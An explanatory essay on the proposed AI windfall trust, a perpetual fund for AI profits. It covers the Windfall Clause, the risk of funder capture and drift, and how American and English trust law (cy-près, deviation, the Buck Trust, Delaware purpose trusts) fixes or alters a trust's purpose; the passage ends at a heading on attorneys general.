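# Keeping a perpetual AI windfall trust faithful to purposes its funders do not share

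## What an AI windfall trust is and how it could lose its purpose

An AI windfall trust is a proposed permanent fund that would collect part of any exceptionally large profits from artificial intelligence and use the money for the benefit of all people. It is meant to address the risk that, if AI systems come to do most paid work, income that people now earn as wages could go instead to the shareholders of a few companies, most of them in one or two countries. Governments can tax those companies, but each government spends its taxes mainly on its own citizens, and a country without an AI industry would have little to tax. A windfall trust would send money across borders, regardless of anyone's nationality, wealth or connection to the companies.

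The likely funders are AI companies, their founders and governments, and any of them may want something from the fund besides the good of everyone. The people in charge of the money will also retire or die, and their successors will be people the fund's founders never met. It is hard to find rules that would keep such a fund to its purpose for decades under those conditions.

### The Windfall Clause

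The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked the idea but did not pursue it for some years, because they doubted that a company's directors could lawfully promise away so much of their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe took up that legal question as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that directors could, as he recounts in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

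*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out the full proposal, a contract that an AI firm would sign long before it had any prospect of enormous profits. The firm would promise to give away part of its profits in any year when they passed a set share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The paper roughly defined a windfall as annual profits of 1% of world output or more. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had come near that level. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was above the 0.1% threshold at which small payments would begin.

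The payment schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. It is an illustration, and a final version was expected to look different. In the worked example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, a little under 2% of that year's world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Payment |
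|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away just under a tenth of its profit. Each rate applies only to profit above its threshold, so the firm always keeps more by earning more.

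A $488 billion fund would give each of today's eight billion or so people about $61 if it were divided equally. If the fund kept the money invested and spent 4% of it a year, each person would get about $2.40 a year. If the whole $488 billion went to the poorest tenth of humanity, each of them would get about $610. How much the money helps people therefore depends greatly on how those in charge decide to use it.

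O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what the promise would cost on the day of signing. They supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise would cost about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. This estimate is their main legal argument, because American courts judge directors by what they could reasonably expect when they made a decision. But the managers who have to honour the promise, probably not the ones who signed it, would give up $488 billion a year, and any original goodwill can't be counted on to survive the increase from $649 million.

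Firms might also try to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss at length how to stop a firm from moving profits into subsidiaries or selling off its AI business. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, still thinks the original clause is "likely insufficient" because companies can shift profits, hide them or reinvest them. She sees more promise in giving a fund shares, which carry a legal claim on a company's future value. The OpenAI Foundation is a large existing example. It held about $130 billion of equity when OpenAI reorganised, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI Foundation to fund global health and AI safety projects*.

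### Funders, trustees and beneficiaries

O'Keefe compares the scheme to a funnel. The schedule sets how much goes in at the top, but somebody still has to decide what comes out at the bottom. *The Windfall Clause* (2020) does not offer a "full blueprint" for distributing the money, but it sketches three possible recipients: a panel of experts making grants, a fund applying AI to the United Nations' development goals, and a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary.

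A trust is an old legal device that separates control of property from the benefit of it. For example, a grandmother might put a house in trust for her grandchildren and make her solicitor the trustee. The solicitor then legally owns the house and can let or sell it, but must use the proceeds for the grandchildren and may not live there rent-free. The grandmother is the funder (lawyers often say "settlor") and the grandchildren are the beneficiaries. The document she signs contains the mandate, which is the trust's purpose and the rules for running it. After handing over the house, she has no general right to direct what happens to it unless she reserved one in that document.

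A windfall trust differs from a family trust in its beneficiaries and its lifespan. Grandchildren notice when the rent stops coming, and they can sue. A person with $61 at stake in a windfall trust is not going to hire a lawyer, although O'Keefe and colleagues expected the beneficiaries of a Windfall Trust to hold trustees to account in the same way. A family trust also usually winds up when the children have grown. A windfall trust would be a perpetual endowment, whose trustees keep the capital invested and spend only what it earns, so the spending need never stop and the fund would outlive everyone who remembers why it began.

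Work on the idea has continued since 2020. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a project to design a fund that "belonged to all of humanity", which the institute was turning into a separate non-profit in late 2024. Its researchers have looked at several legal forms other than the ordinary trust, including a Swiss association and the *waqf*, or Islamic perpetual endowment, according to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* instead describes the organisation that now has the name as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects.

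### What the payers want

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues listed four criteria for choosing who distributes the money. The distributor should do as much good as possible per dollar, be accountable to outsiders, be seen by the public as legitimate, and be one that firms are willing to sign up to. A shorter version from the year before, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), lists two aims that may conflict: distributors should promote "the common good" and also serve "Developers' interests".

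The clause is voluntary, and if no firm signs there is no fund. The 2020 paper therefore discusses benefits, such as public credit for the gift or some influence over the spending, that a distributor could offer firms without undermining its other qualities. It acknowledges that its criteria for a distributor would sometimes conflict.

The Windfall Trust sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues could lose its purpose by overpaying for the firm that funded it. The trust might one day buy the firm or some of its assets. If it paid $400 billion for a business worth $300 billion, shareholders would recover $100 billion of the donation at the expense of the trust's beneficiaries, the people of the world. At a fair price the purchase would do no harm, and might be a good way to give everyone a share in the AI industry. Trustees with friends at the company should therefore not be the ones to agree the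 price. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a majority of living beneficiaries might have to consent. That would be a strong check, but no one knows how to hold such a vote.

The contract has a similar weakness. The firm makes its promise to the distributor, so if the firm stops paying, the distributor has to sue. Its trustees will be reluctant to do so if they owe their seats to the firm.

The reasons O'Keefe and colleagues give for a firm to sign are mostly about the firm's own interests: a better reputation, easier hiring, and less risk that governments will tax it heavily or seize it. They cite the precedent of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that its profits became a political embarrassment. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for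 social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A gift made for self-protection can still do good, as this one would have by paying for welfare. The danger comes later, if the original motive lapses while the payer still has some control over the money.

Ethan Zuckerman sees possible motives of this kind behind current proposals for an American AI wealth fund. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability (Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated the idea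 of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. In June, President Trump was planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half, though no legal mechanism for it existed, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. Any of these proposals might benefit American citizens but would give nothing to someone in Malawi.

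A government that did pay for people abroad might have its own purposes too. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found that some supporters of sharing AI's benefits want to help poorer countries grow or gain more control over their own technology. Others want to strengthen alliances and win support for policies such as export controls. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones.

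### Four ways to fail

Imagine an AI company sets up the Eight Billion Fund in 2035 and gives it a tenth of the company's shares. Nine trustees run it and choose their own successors. The mandate requires them to improve the lives of all people impartially and to spend half of each year's budget on retraining workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The fund's office and assets are in a small country with reliable courts.

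The trust could drift from its mandate gradually, without anyone planning it. Trustees tend to pick successors they know and trust, and those people tend to live in the same few cities. Each year a little more money could go to the universities and hospitals there, on the reasonable grounds that medical research eventually helps everyone. The poorest countries' share could fall from 70% in 2035 to 15% in 2070 without dropping enough in any single year to alarm anybody.

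Capture is control by people who use the fund for their own ends. Suppose the company suggests some retired executives as trustees, and the board accepts them gladly because it has too few people who understand the industry. After twelve years they hold five of the nine seats. The fund then buys the company's loss-making data centres for more than they are worth. Staff, politicians or the trustees themselves could also capture the fund.

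Under obsolescence, the trustees remain faithful to the mandate, but following it no longer does much good. By 2060 there may be hardly any jobs left to retrain for. If so, the trustees would still have to spend half the budget on retraining courses, and millions of people would earn certificates that no employer wants.

Expropriation happens when a state takes the fund's assets or control over them. In a budget crisis, for example, the host country's parliament could pass a law moving the fund's shares into the national treasury, or it could leave the shares in place and give a minister the right to appoint the trustees. To guard against this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested setting up several trusts in different countries, with a way to cut off payments to any that went wrong.

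In practice these overlap. Politicians who lobby their way onto the board have captured the fund, while politicians who pass a law to get seats have expropriated it, but a beneficiary might not care about the difference. Drift is even harder to identify because people must first agree on what the mandate meant. O'Keefe and colleagues left open whether their expert panel should count the welfare of animals and of future generations. If the Eight Billion Fund's trustees began to count them in 2050, some people would call it drift and others a better understanding of the mandate.

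Safeguards against one of these failures can also make another more likely. A mandate that nobody can alter protects well against scheming trustees but is very likely to become obsolete. A power to amend the mandate that let trustees drop the retraining rule once it stopped making sense would also let the retired executives drop the word "impartially".

### Whose wishes count

Lawyers and philanthropists have long argued about donor intent, or how far a charity must follow the wishes of the person who funded it. In the usual account, a rich founder leaves money for a specific purpose, and later trustees with different tastes spend it on something else. The founder's wishes are the standard, and the task is to protect them from the trustees.

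An AI windfall trust may also need protection from its funder. If a company paid mainly to avoid regulation, or a government paid to win allies, the funder's real motives are the wrong guide to how the trust should act. The trust has to be judged by the impartial purpose in its mandate.

Several familiar remedies are therefore doubtful. Defenders of donor intent often want the donor or the donor's family to have a seat on the board or a right to sue, but at a windfall trust either could give the company influence over a fund that is meant to be independent of it. For the same reason, the funder should not interpret ambiguous clauses in the mandate. Unlike the classic donor, who is dead, an AI company under a windfall clause would still be operating, powerful and due to make another payment the next year, so trustees might worry that displeasing it would put that payment at risk.

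This suspicion can go too far. O'Keefe told his interviewer that many people in AI want to do good but feel held back by economics and by their legal duties to shareholders. He expected support from managers and employees to count for a lot in whether firms signed. A founder who cares about everyone might be the fund's best guard against lazy or self-serving trustees, and if she gave up all influence, her successors at the company would have one less person to answer to. However, the rules have to be written before anyone knows whether the funder is sincere, and a sincere founder may sell her shares. The rules therefore have to work with an insincere funder too, but if they treat every funder as an enemy, the fund may get no money.

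### Where evidence can come from

No AI windfall trust has run for decades, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Trust law sets out what trustees must do and what judges may change, but many breaches never reach a judge. Court cases show how the rules work under strain, but they over-represent disputes between people with money to litigate. Histories of foundations that went astray can show how drift and capture happen step by step, but not how common they are, because historians seldom write about boards that did their job. Funds paid for by their opponents, such as an industry under legal pressure, come closest to the conflict between payer and purpose, but there are few of them, and most were backed by a government or court. Only very old endowments give direct evidence of what happens over centuries, and those that vanished early left the fewest records. Public wealth funds are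 the nearest in size, though a state can rewrite their rules in a way that a private funder cannot. The bodies meant to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their public purposes provide evidence from the right industry under the right kind of pressure, but only over a few years. Simple mathematical models of board rules can cover any length of time. For example, they can estimate how quickly a board that picks its own successors moves away from its founders' views, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about how closely new members resemble old ones.

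## How trust law fixes a purpose and when a court may change it

A company that signs a windfall trust's founding document in 2035 cannot know how a judge will interpret it in 2070, but much depends on the type of trust. In both American and English law, the rules on how long a trust may last and who can change its purpose differ for trusts that benefit particular people, trusts for charity and trusts for other purposes.

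### Why most trusts need beneficiaries

A grandmother who puts a house in trust for her grandchildren creates a private trust, which works because the grandchildren can sue to enforce it. If she instead left the house "for the encouragement of good conversation", nobody would have the right to sue a trustee who took it for his own use, and judges traditionally refused to uphold such trusts.

Private trusts also face a time limit of roughly a century. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a recipient's right to the property must become definite, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Judges developed the rule to stop dead owners from tying up property indefinitely.

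Charitable trusts are exempt from both restrictions. They do not need identifiable beneficiaries because a public official, usually the state's attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf. Courts let them last forever because the public benefits from them. The Delaware Court of Chancery, in *In re Latimer Trust* (2013), traced the idea of charity to an English statute of 1601, which listed the repair of bridges and the "marriages of poor maids" as charitable purposes. Modern American courts mostly use a shorter list: relieving poverty, advancing education or religion, promoting health, governmental purposes, and anything else that benefits the community.

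A Texas appeals court ruled in *Marsh v. Frost National Bank* (2004) that a plan to give money to every American adult was generous but not charitable. Charles Walker, who died in 2000, left a handwritten will that set aside some land to start a "James Madison Fund", which would grow until it could give each adult a million dollars. Walker estimated that $1 million at 6% interest would take about 346 years to grow large enough. The judges relied on the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which gives the example of a fund that pays a certain sum to every inhabitant of a city, "whether rich or poor". Such a fund is not charitable because it benefits each inhabitant but not the community as such. The time limit on non-charitable trusts therefore applied to Walker's fund, and his plan was void unless a lower court could rework it to fit.

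The Windfall Trust that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, with every living person as an equal beneficiary, looks much like Walker's fund. It might do better in court, because the Texas judges remarked that nobody had given them evidence of a wider social benefit, and the trust's mandate could explain why universal payments matter when wages are disappearing. A fund that paid only people in need would have no such difficulty. Treating the Windfall Trust as a private trust would not help, because judges also dislike private trusts with enormous numbers of beneficiaries. In 1986 an English court refused to uphold one for the roughly 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because the class was too big to administer.

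In some American states, a settlor can avoid this by creating a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose without having to be charitable. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, such a trust normally lasts only 21 years, and if a court finds that it holds more than it needs, the surplus usually goes back to the settlor. The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that these restrictions are a problem for people who want a trust to own a business permanently and run it with employees and the community in mind. Oregon passed a separate law for them in 2019.

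Delaware is even more permissive. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which became law in August 2025, a trust needs only a declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". It does not need a beneficiary, and receiving money from it does not make someone a beneficiary. Northern Trust's *Advantages of Delaware Trusts* (2026) adds that Delaware repealed its rule against perpetuities in 1995, so a trust there can hold shares or cash indefinitely, though it can hold land directly for only 110 years. The body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors is a Delaware purpose trust.

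A trust to pay every human being equally could therefore last forever under Delaware law. Its eight billion recipients would have no rights as beneficiaries, and the founding document could name a single "enforcer" as the only person able to sue. The funder would also normally lose the tax deduction for charitable gifts, which would matter to a funder who paid out of self-interest.

### When a purpose fails

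A charity that cannot carry out the terms of a gift has to choose, as Tait (2018) puts it, whether to "keep a promise or meet a need". To meet the need, it usually has to ask a court to apply cy-près, Norman French for "as near as possible". If the judge finds that the original purpose has failed, the judge picks a new one close to it.

According to *Beyond Donor Intent*, American judges traditionally required proof that the trust's purpose had become impossible or impracticable, that it was truly charitable, and that the donor had a "general" charitable intent, meaning that she would rather see the trust revised than ended. Without general intent, the money went back to the donor or, more often, to the donor's estate. In *Evans v. Abney*, for example, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1970, a Georgia senator had left land for a park that only white people could use, and the Constitution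 no longer allowed anyone to run it that way. LawShelf's *Modification of Charitable Trusts* explains that opening the park to everyone would have gone against the senator's intentions because he had opposed integration. The trust failed, and his heirs got the land.

The Uniform Trust Code makes that outcome much less likely. Under section 413, which appears in the Vermont Statutes' *Cy pres* provision, a judge may step in when a charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". The trust does not fail, the property does not go back to the settlor, and nobody has to prove a general intent. According to the Restatement's commentary, a purpose is not "wasteful" merely because there is a better use for the money. Not every state has the code. According to the state-by-state table *Cy Pres Doctrine*, as of about 2005 Alaska had neither a statute nor a case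 on cy-près, and Arizona's courts had twice avoided deciding whether the doctrine existed there.

English judges have more room to change a purpose. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, a purpose may change if others have since provided for it adequately, if it has become useless or harmful, or if it is otherwise no longer a "suitable and effective" way to use the money. The court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, must consider the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions. Trustees have a duty to seek a change when the case calls for one.

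Delaware has the strictest test for changing a trust's purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter, a judge may change the purpose only if it becomes unconstitutional or the trust would otherwise serve no purpose. Since 2007, Delaware has applied this test to purpose trusts as well as charities.

| | When a court may change the purpose | What guides the choice of a new one |
|---|---|---|
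| Uniform Trust Code | It is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful | The settlor's charitable purposes |
| Delaware | It is unconstitutional, or the trust no longer serves any purpose | The settlor's purposes, unless the document provides for the case |
| England and Wales | It is spent, unworkable, useless or harmful, or no longer a suitable and effective use of the money | The spirit of the gift, closeness to the old purpose, and usefulness today |

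The Latimer case illustrates how strict Delaware is about changing a trust's purpose. In 1924 Mary Latimer put $5,000 in trust to look after two burial plots in Wilmington. By 2013 the fund had grown to about $500,000, and the trustee had spent money on the plots only once in ten years, $13,070.50. The cemetery around them had 22,000 graves and ran at a loss, so it asked for 3% of the fund a year, or about $15,000. The judge denied the request, refusing to act as an "equitable Robin Hood". The trust was not charitable, nobody alleged that its purpose was unlawful, and the statute on altering purposes did not cover burial plots.

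For an AI windfall trust this rigidity may be welcome. Trustees could not get a Delaware judge to approve a pet project merely by showing that it would do more good. A mandate to "improve the lives of all people" is also so broad that it could hardly fail under any of the three tests, and a court would rarely have grounds to change it.

When a purpose fails, choosing a new one involves a lot of guesswork. Gertrude Guiteras of Rhode Island, who died in 1940, left a fund to support free public libraries in Matanzas, Cuba, in memory of her father. Her trustees opened a library there in 1951 and built it up to more than 12,000 books. After the revolution of 1959, officials removed the American magazines and mounted guns on the library's roof, and the American embargo of 1962 led the trustee to stop sending money. The trustee let the income accumulate for some years, hoping conditions would improve,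 then proposed giving it to a refugee organisation that could help poor citizens of Matanzas.

In *Industrial National Bank v. Guiteras* (1970), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island agreed that cy-près applied and rejected a policy of "wait and see." The judges found a general charitable intent mainly in the will itself, since the testator had left most of her estate to charities, and they treated the library as her preferred way of being charitable. A lower court would choose the new use for the income from the fund, which was then worth more than $990,000. The judges left open the possibility of the money one day going back to Matanzas.

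### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck's will produced the best-known American argument over whether a charitable purpose can fail because it is inefficient. Buck lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. When she died in 1975, she left the rest of her estate for "care for the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". Her main asset was 69,156 shares in a small oil company, which tax officials accepted as worth about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company at $3,665 a share, and the gift became worth $253 million. By early 1987 it was worth about $450 million.

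She had named the San Francisco Foundation, which served five Bay Area counties, to distribute the money. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes Marin as the second-wealthiest county in the United States at the time. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, Marin had 7% of the Bay Area's population, and the foundation was spending three times as much there as in all the other counties combined.

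The foundation could change the rule by using its "variance power" or by asking a court for cy-près. Its governing documents gave it the variance power, which is common among community foundations and let its distribution committee redirect gifts without going to court, but only by unanimous vote. In January 1984 the committee voted four to two in favour, with one abstention. It treated that majority as enough to seek cy-près and filed its petition four days later. It told Marin's leaders the day before it filed.

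The foundation argued in its petition that with so much money and such a rich county, obeying the will had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, or that Marin had run out of needs. Its own consultant had earlier concluded that probably no amount of giving would eliminate a community's legitimate needs. Dale reports that almost all legal observers thought the existing case law too narrow for the foundation to win.

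The trial began in February 1986 with about three dozen lawyers. Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still argue that its Marin spending was inefficient, so it put its own staff on the stand to criticise grants it had previously praised. Marin's charities called the resulting document a "hit list" and became much more determined opponents. California's attorney general, who had earlier raised the possibility of "saturation" in Marin, opposed the petition. By then several members of the foundation's committee had been replaced.

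In July 1986 the foundation dropped its petition and resigned. Some of the parties who supported it continued the case, so the judge still had to rule. In August he held that cy-près did not apply, because greater need elsewhere did not make a gift to Marin impracticable. Nobody appealed. The lawyers were paid more than $12 million from the trust. According to its *Our History* page, the new Marin Community Foundation took over in January 1987.

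No one appealed, so the ruling binds no other court, and Dale is firm that it changed no law. It is still the clearest illustration of how American judges think about the question. An English court might have been more sympathetic, since it could have asked whether a rule written for a modest bequest was still "suitable and effective" for $450 million.

The foundation's best argument was that Mrs Buck might have shared her gift with neighbouring counties had she known how large it would become. John Simon, a Yale professor, called this unexpected growth "posthumous surprise". Her lawyer, who had lived next door to her for decades, was sure that she would not have shared it, and the judge agreed. Dale suggests, half joking, that donors who feel the same should say in their wills that they really mean it.

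An AI windfall trust needs some version of that sentence because it is designed for a fund that may grow surprisingly large. The Buck ruling suggests that if the mandate covers only one country, no judge will extend it to poorer ones merely because the fund has become very large. Under the same reasoning, if the mandate is impartial, trustees cannot redirect the money to the home country.

Part of the Buck money was eventually used to benefit people outside the county. In hearings on how to spend it, the judge considered 21 proposals for projects to benefit "all humankind", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*, attributing the phrase to the will. The clause that Dale quotes requires only that the money be spent in Marin, and it doesn't prevent people elsewhere from benefiting. One of the winning proposals became the Buck Institute for Research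 on Aging.

### Changing the means and keeping the purpose

The doctrine of deviation lets a court solve many problems by changing how a trust operates without changing its purpose. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, enacted in the Wyoming Statutes as *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances*, lets a court alter administrative terms when keeping them would be "impracticable or wasteful" or would impair how the trust is run. If circumstances arise that the settlor did not foresee, the court may also change who gets what, provided the change serves the trust's purposes and, as far as practicable, the settlor's "probable intention". The Barnes Foundation, an art collection in Pennsylvania, moved its paintings to a new building in Philadelphia under this doctrine.

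A deviation case is much easier to win than a cy-près case, so lawyers dispute which doctrine applies. If the Eight Billion Fund's retraining rule is a method of improving people's lives, a judge can drop it under section 412 once the jobs have gone. If retraining is a second purpose, the trustees have to show that it has failed. A drafter can settle this in advance by writing that retraining is a means to the wider end and that trustees may replace it when it stops working, though this wording would also give captured trustees more freedom.

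Instead of a trust, a funder could set up a nonprofit corporation, as OpenAI's founders did. A corporation's purpose is in its charter, which the directors can amend by a vote in most American states, sometimes after notifying the attorney general. This makes a corporation easier to adapt than a trust, but also easier to capture. Money that donors gave for a narrower purpose normally remains tied to that purpose. English law has moved charitable companies and trusts closer together. *Charities Act 2022*, by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, explains that charitable companies now face additional tests when they change their purposes, which may make changes harder to get.

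### How a funder can get back in

In states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, a settlor may revoke a trust unless the document expressly makes it irrevocable. A company that funds a trust but dislikes its purpose could therefore cancel it if the document omits that provision.

Delaware allows even an irrevocable trust to be changed without a judge. Under the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), the people concerned may rewrite such a trust by agreement, unless its document expressly rules that out. For a trust with no beneficiaries, the 2025 act requires the consent of any serving enforcers instead of any beneficiary's. The law firm Morris Nichols, in its *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), presents this as a way to avoid the time and expense of going to court.

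This procedure is alarming for a windfall trust because the Delaware rule that protects a trust's purpose makes an exception for it. The company, the trustees and the enforcer could quickly agree to delete the word "equally". A human settlor eventually dies and can no longer take part, but a company might exist forever.

A trust can include a clause forbidding such agreements, but whether the clause holds depends on the legislature. Under the 2016 version of that section of the Delaware Code, the parties could override even a ban on amendments and could violate a "material purpose" of the trust. The 2025 act also applies to trusts "whenever created", so a future legislature could presumably pass a law that weakens existing trusts.

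Powers that a funder reserves for itself need as much care. Northern Trust describes the "directed trust", in which an outside adviser tells the trustee how to invest or whom to pay. The trustee is not liable for following the adviser's investment directions unless it commits wilful misconduct itself, and it has no duty to warn anyone that the directions are bad. A funder that kept the adviser's role could control the fund even if the board looked independent.

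Reversion, the return of the money to the funder if the purpose fails, gives the funder a reason to want it to fail. A company that would get its shares back if payments abroad became impossible might not lobby very hard against a law banning such payments. The Uniform Trust Code limits reversion clauses, as the Utah Code's *Cy pres* section illustrates. A clause that sends the property to a non-charitable recipient normally overrides the court's power to find a new charitable use only in the trust's first 21 years (30 in Arkansas), or if the property is to return to a settlor who is "still living". It is unclear what "still living" means for a corporation. Delaware lets the trust document override the default against reversion.

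A safer clause sends the money to another charity if the purpose fails. That charity then has an interest in the failure, which is why, in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Division of World Missions*, a Texas school board next in line for a bequest opposed a church's plan to spend money left for work in China on work in Taiwan and Hong Kong instead. But this is less worrying than a claim by the funder, because the other charity has no power over the next payment.

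### A settlor who never shared the aim

Judges in these cases keep returning to what the settlor intended. That works tolerably well for Mrs Buck. But suppose the Eight Billion Fund exists because, in 2035, a competition regulator let the company buy a rival on condition that it put a tenth of its shares into the fund. In an email, the chief executive called the fund "the toll". By 2060 there are no jobs left to retrain people for, and the trustees ask a judge for a new use for the retraining half of the budget. The company's lawyer produces the email, says the company only ever wanted workers who could use its products, and proposes courses in those products.

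No reported judgment seems to deal directly with a settlor like this. The well-established distinction between intention and motive answers part of the problem. A man who leaves his fortune to a hospital to spite his children has still left it to the hospital. Likewise, the company meant to sign a document with those terms, and its reasons for signing do not make the trust less valid or change the meaning of "all people".

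The difficulty comes when the trust's wording does not cover a problem. In the Guiteras case, the Rhode Island judges quoted a standard textbook, which says that a court applying cy-près is guessing what the donor would have wanted had she thought about the problem. That is a reasonable thing to guess about a generous woman who loved libraries. But a company that gave up shares because it had to would probably have wanted them back, so a judge who took the question literally would end up helping the one party that never wanted the fund to work.

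So there is a good case for reading the document alone. The Rhode Island court looked for the donor's intention in the will first and accepted outside evidence only where the will left it unclear. The case is stronger with an unwilling funder, because the regulator gave something up in exchange for the document's words, and the company should not be able to weaken them later by citing its private intentions. Evidence of those intentions is also easy to create. A company that expected a dispute in 2060 could put a helpful memo in its files in 2035. The witnesses would also be worse than in the Buck case, since Mrs Buck's lawyer had known her for decades, while the company's lawyer would be speaking for directors who had retired long ago and may never have agreed with each other.

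The argument for admitting outside evidence is that documents are often vague, and that such evidence can help the fund as well as hurt it. Letters between the company and the regulator might show that both sides saw retraining as one example of helping people through the change. The company may have boasted in public that the fund was for everyone. A strict rule would exclude all this. The company could still challenge the trust, since under the Uniform Trust Code a court can correct a proven mistake even in clear wording, and can set aside a trust obtained by fraud or duress. A regulator that threatens to use its lawful powers is not usually committing duress, but if it exceeded them, the company could argue that it had.

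The most sensible rule would let a judge consider what the parties told each other but not what they kept to themselves. The judge could admit the letters, the drafts and the public promises, and ignore the email about the toll. Courts already read contracts roughly this way, and a trust that began as part of a bargain is more like a contract than a widow's will is.

The bargain may also weaken a claim to get the money back. *The Problem of Surpluses in Funds Raised By Public Appeal* discusses *Re Gillingham*, an English case about money left over from an appeal after a bus ran into a column of marine cadets in 1951. The judge ordered a search for the donors so that they could be repaid. He distinguished them from people who had paid under a contract, who had received what they paid for and could ask for nothing more. By the same reasoning, the company may have no claim to its money because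 it got its merger. The analogy isn't exact, because the donors gave willingly, but it suggests that the founding document should record what the company received.

Another approach is to have a charity that sincerely wants the fund act as settlor. The charity could create the trust with $100 and write the mandate, and the company would then owe its payments to the charity, which would pass them on. The relevant intention would be the charity's. This might not work completely, because the Uniform Trust Code treats anyone who contributes property as a settlor of that part, and a judge might disregard a charity that only passed the money on. As a further safeguard, the document could include the company's promise never to seek the money's return or offer evidence of its own wishes.

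### A trust to pay every human being equally

Suppose a company creates the Equal Share Trust in Delaware with $488 billion. Each year the trust must pay its income by bank transfer in equal shares to every human being, or about $2.40 each. Under the reasoning in *Marsh*, it is not a charity, so it is a purpose trust. It can last forever, but a judge can change its purpose only under Delaware's narrow test.

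Suppose that by 2050 banks have disappeared and people receive money through personal AI agents. A court could use deviation to replace bank transfers, because they are a method of payment and changing them leaves the purpose intact. Suppose that a few years later several million people make digital copies of themselves, and the copies apply for shares. Neither doctrine would apply, because the purpose has not failed and the administrative terms still work, so the trustees would ask the court to interpret the words "human being". The judge would probably start from what the phrase meant when the company signed, and might well reject the copies' claims. A drafter who wanted the copies to qualify would have to say so in the trust's terms.

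If a hostile government ruling 200 million people began confiscating every payment that crossed its border, the trustees of a charity under the Uniform Trust Code could argue that its purpose had become impossible for those people. A judge could then apply that part of the money cy-près, perhaps to refugees from the country, on the model of Guiteras. Delaware's test would not be met, because nothing is unconstitutional and the trust still serves its purpose for everyone else. The trustees there would have to ask for deviation, for instance permission to hold the undelivered shares until they could deliver them, or to pay through a channel the government could not reach. If the hostile state were the one where the fund kept its assets, and it seized them, none of these doctrines would bring the money back.

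Finally, if a crash wiped out nine-tenths of the fund, each person's share would fall to about 24 cents a year. If each payment cost 30 cents to make, the trust could no longer fulfil its purpose. The judge should try deviation first, because paying $2.40 every ten years would keep the shares equal and cut the cost of delivery by nine-tenths. If even that cost more than it delivered, the trust would arguably serve no purpose, and Delaware's version of cy-près would apply. The court would then direct the money to something consistent with the original aim, such as cash for the poorest. Delaware also lets trustees close a trust without going to court if its running costs defeat its purpose, but they must then distribute what is left among the beneficiaries, and this trust has none.

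## Who can enforce a trust's purpose in court

The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000) lets a judge step in when an interested person brings a case or when some other law provides for it. Courts do not inspect trusts on their own initiative, so if the trustees of the Eight Billion Fund spent a little more each year on hospitals near their homes, and nobody had the right to sue, they could continue for decades.

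Under the old common law, a trust for a pet, like the trust for good conversation, had no beneficiary who could enforce it, because an animal cannot sue. The code now lets the founding document name an enforcer, and a court can appoint one if the document doesn't. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer.

Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a $61 share of a windfall trust. Charity law handles this by letting a few people sue on everyone's behalf. The third edition of the Restatement of Trusts lists them as the attorney general or another public officer, a co-trustee or successor trustee, the settlor, and anyone else with a "special interest" in enforcing the trust.

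### The attorney general

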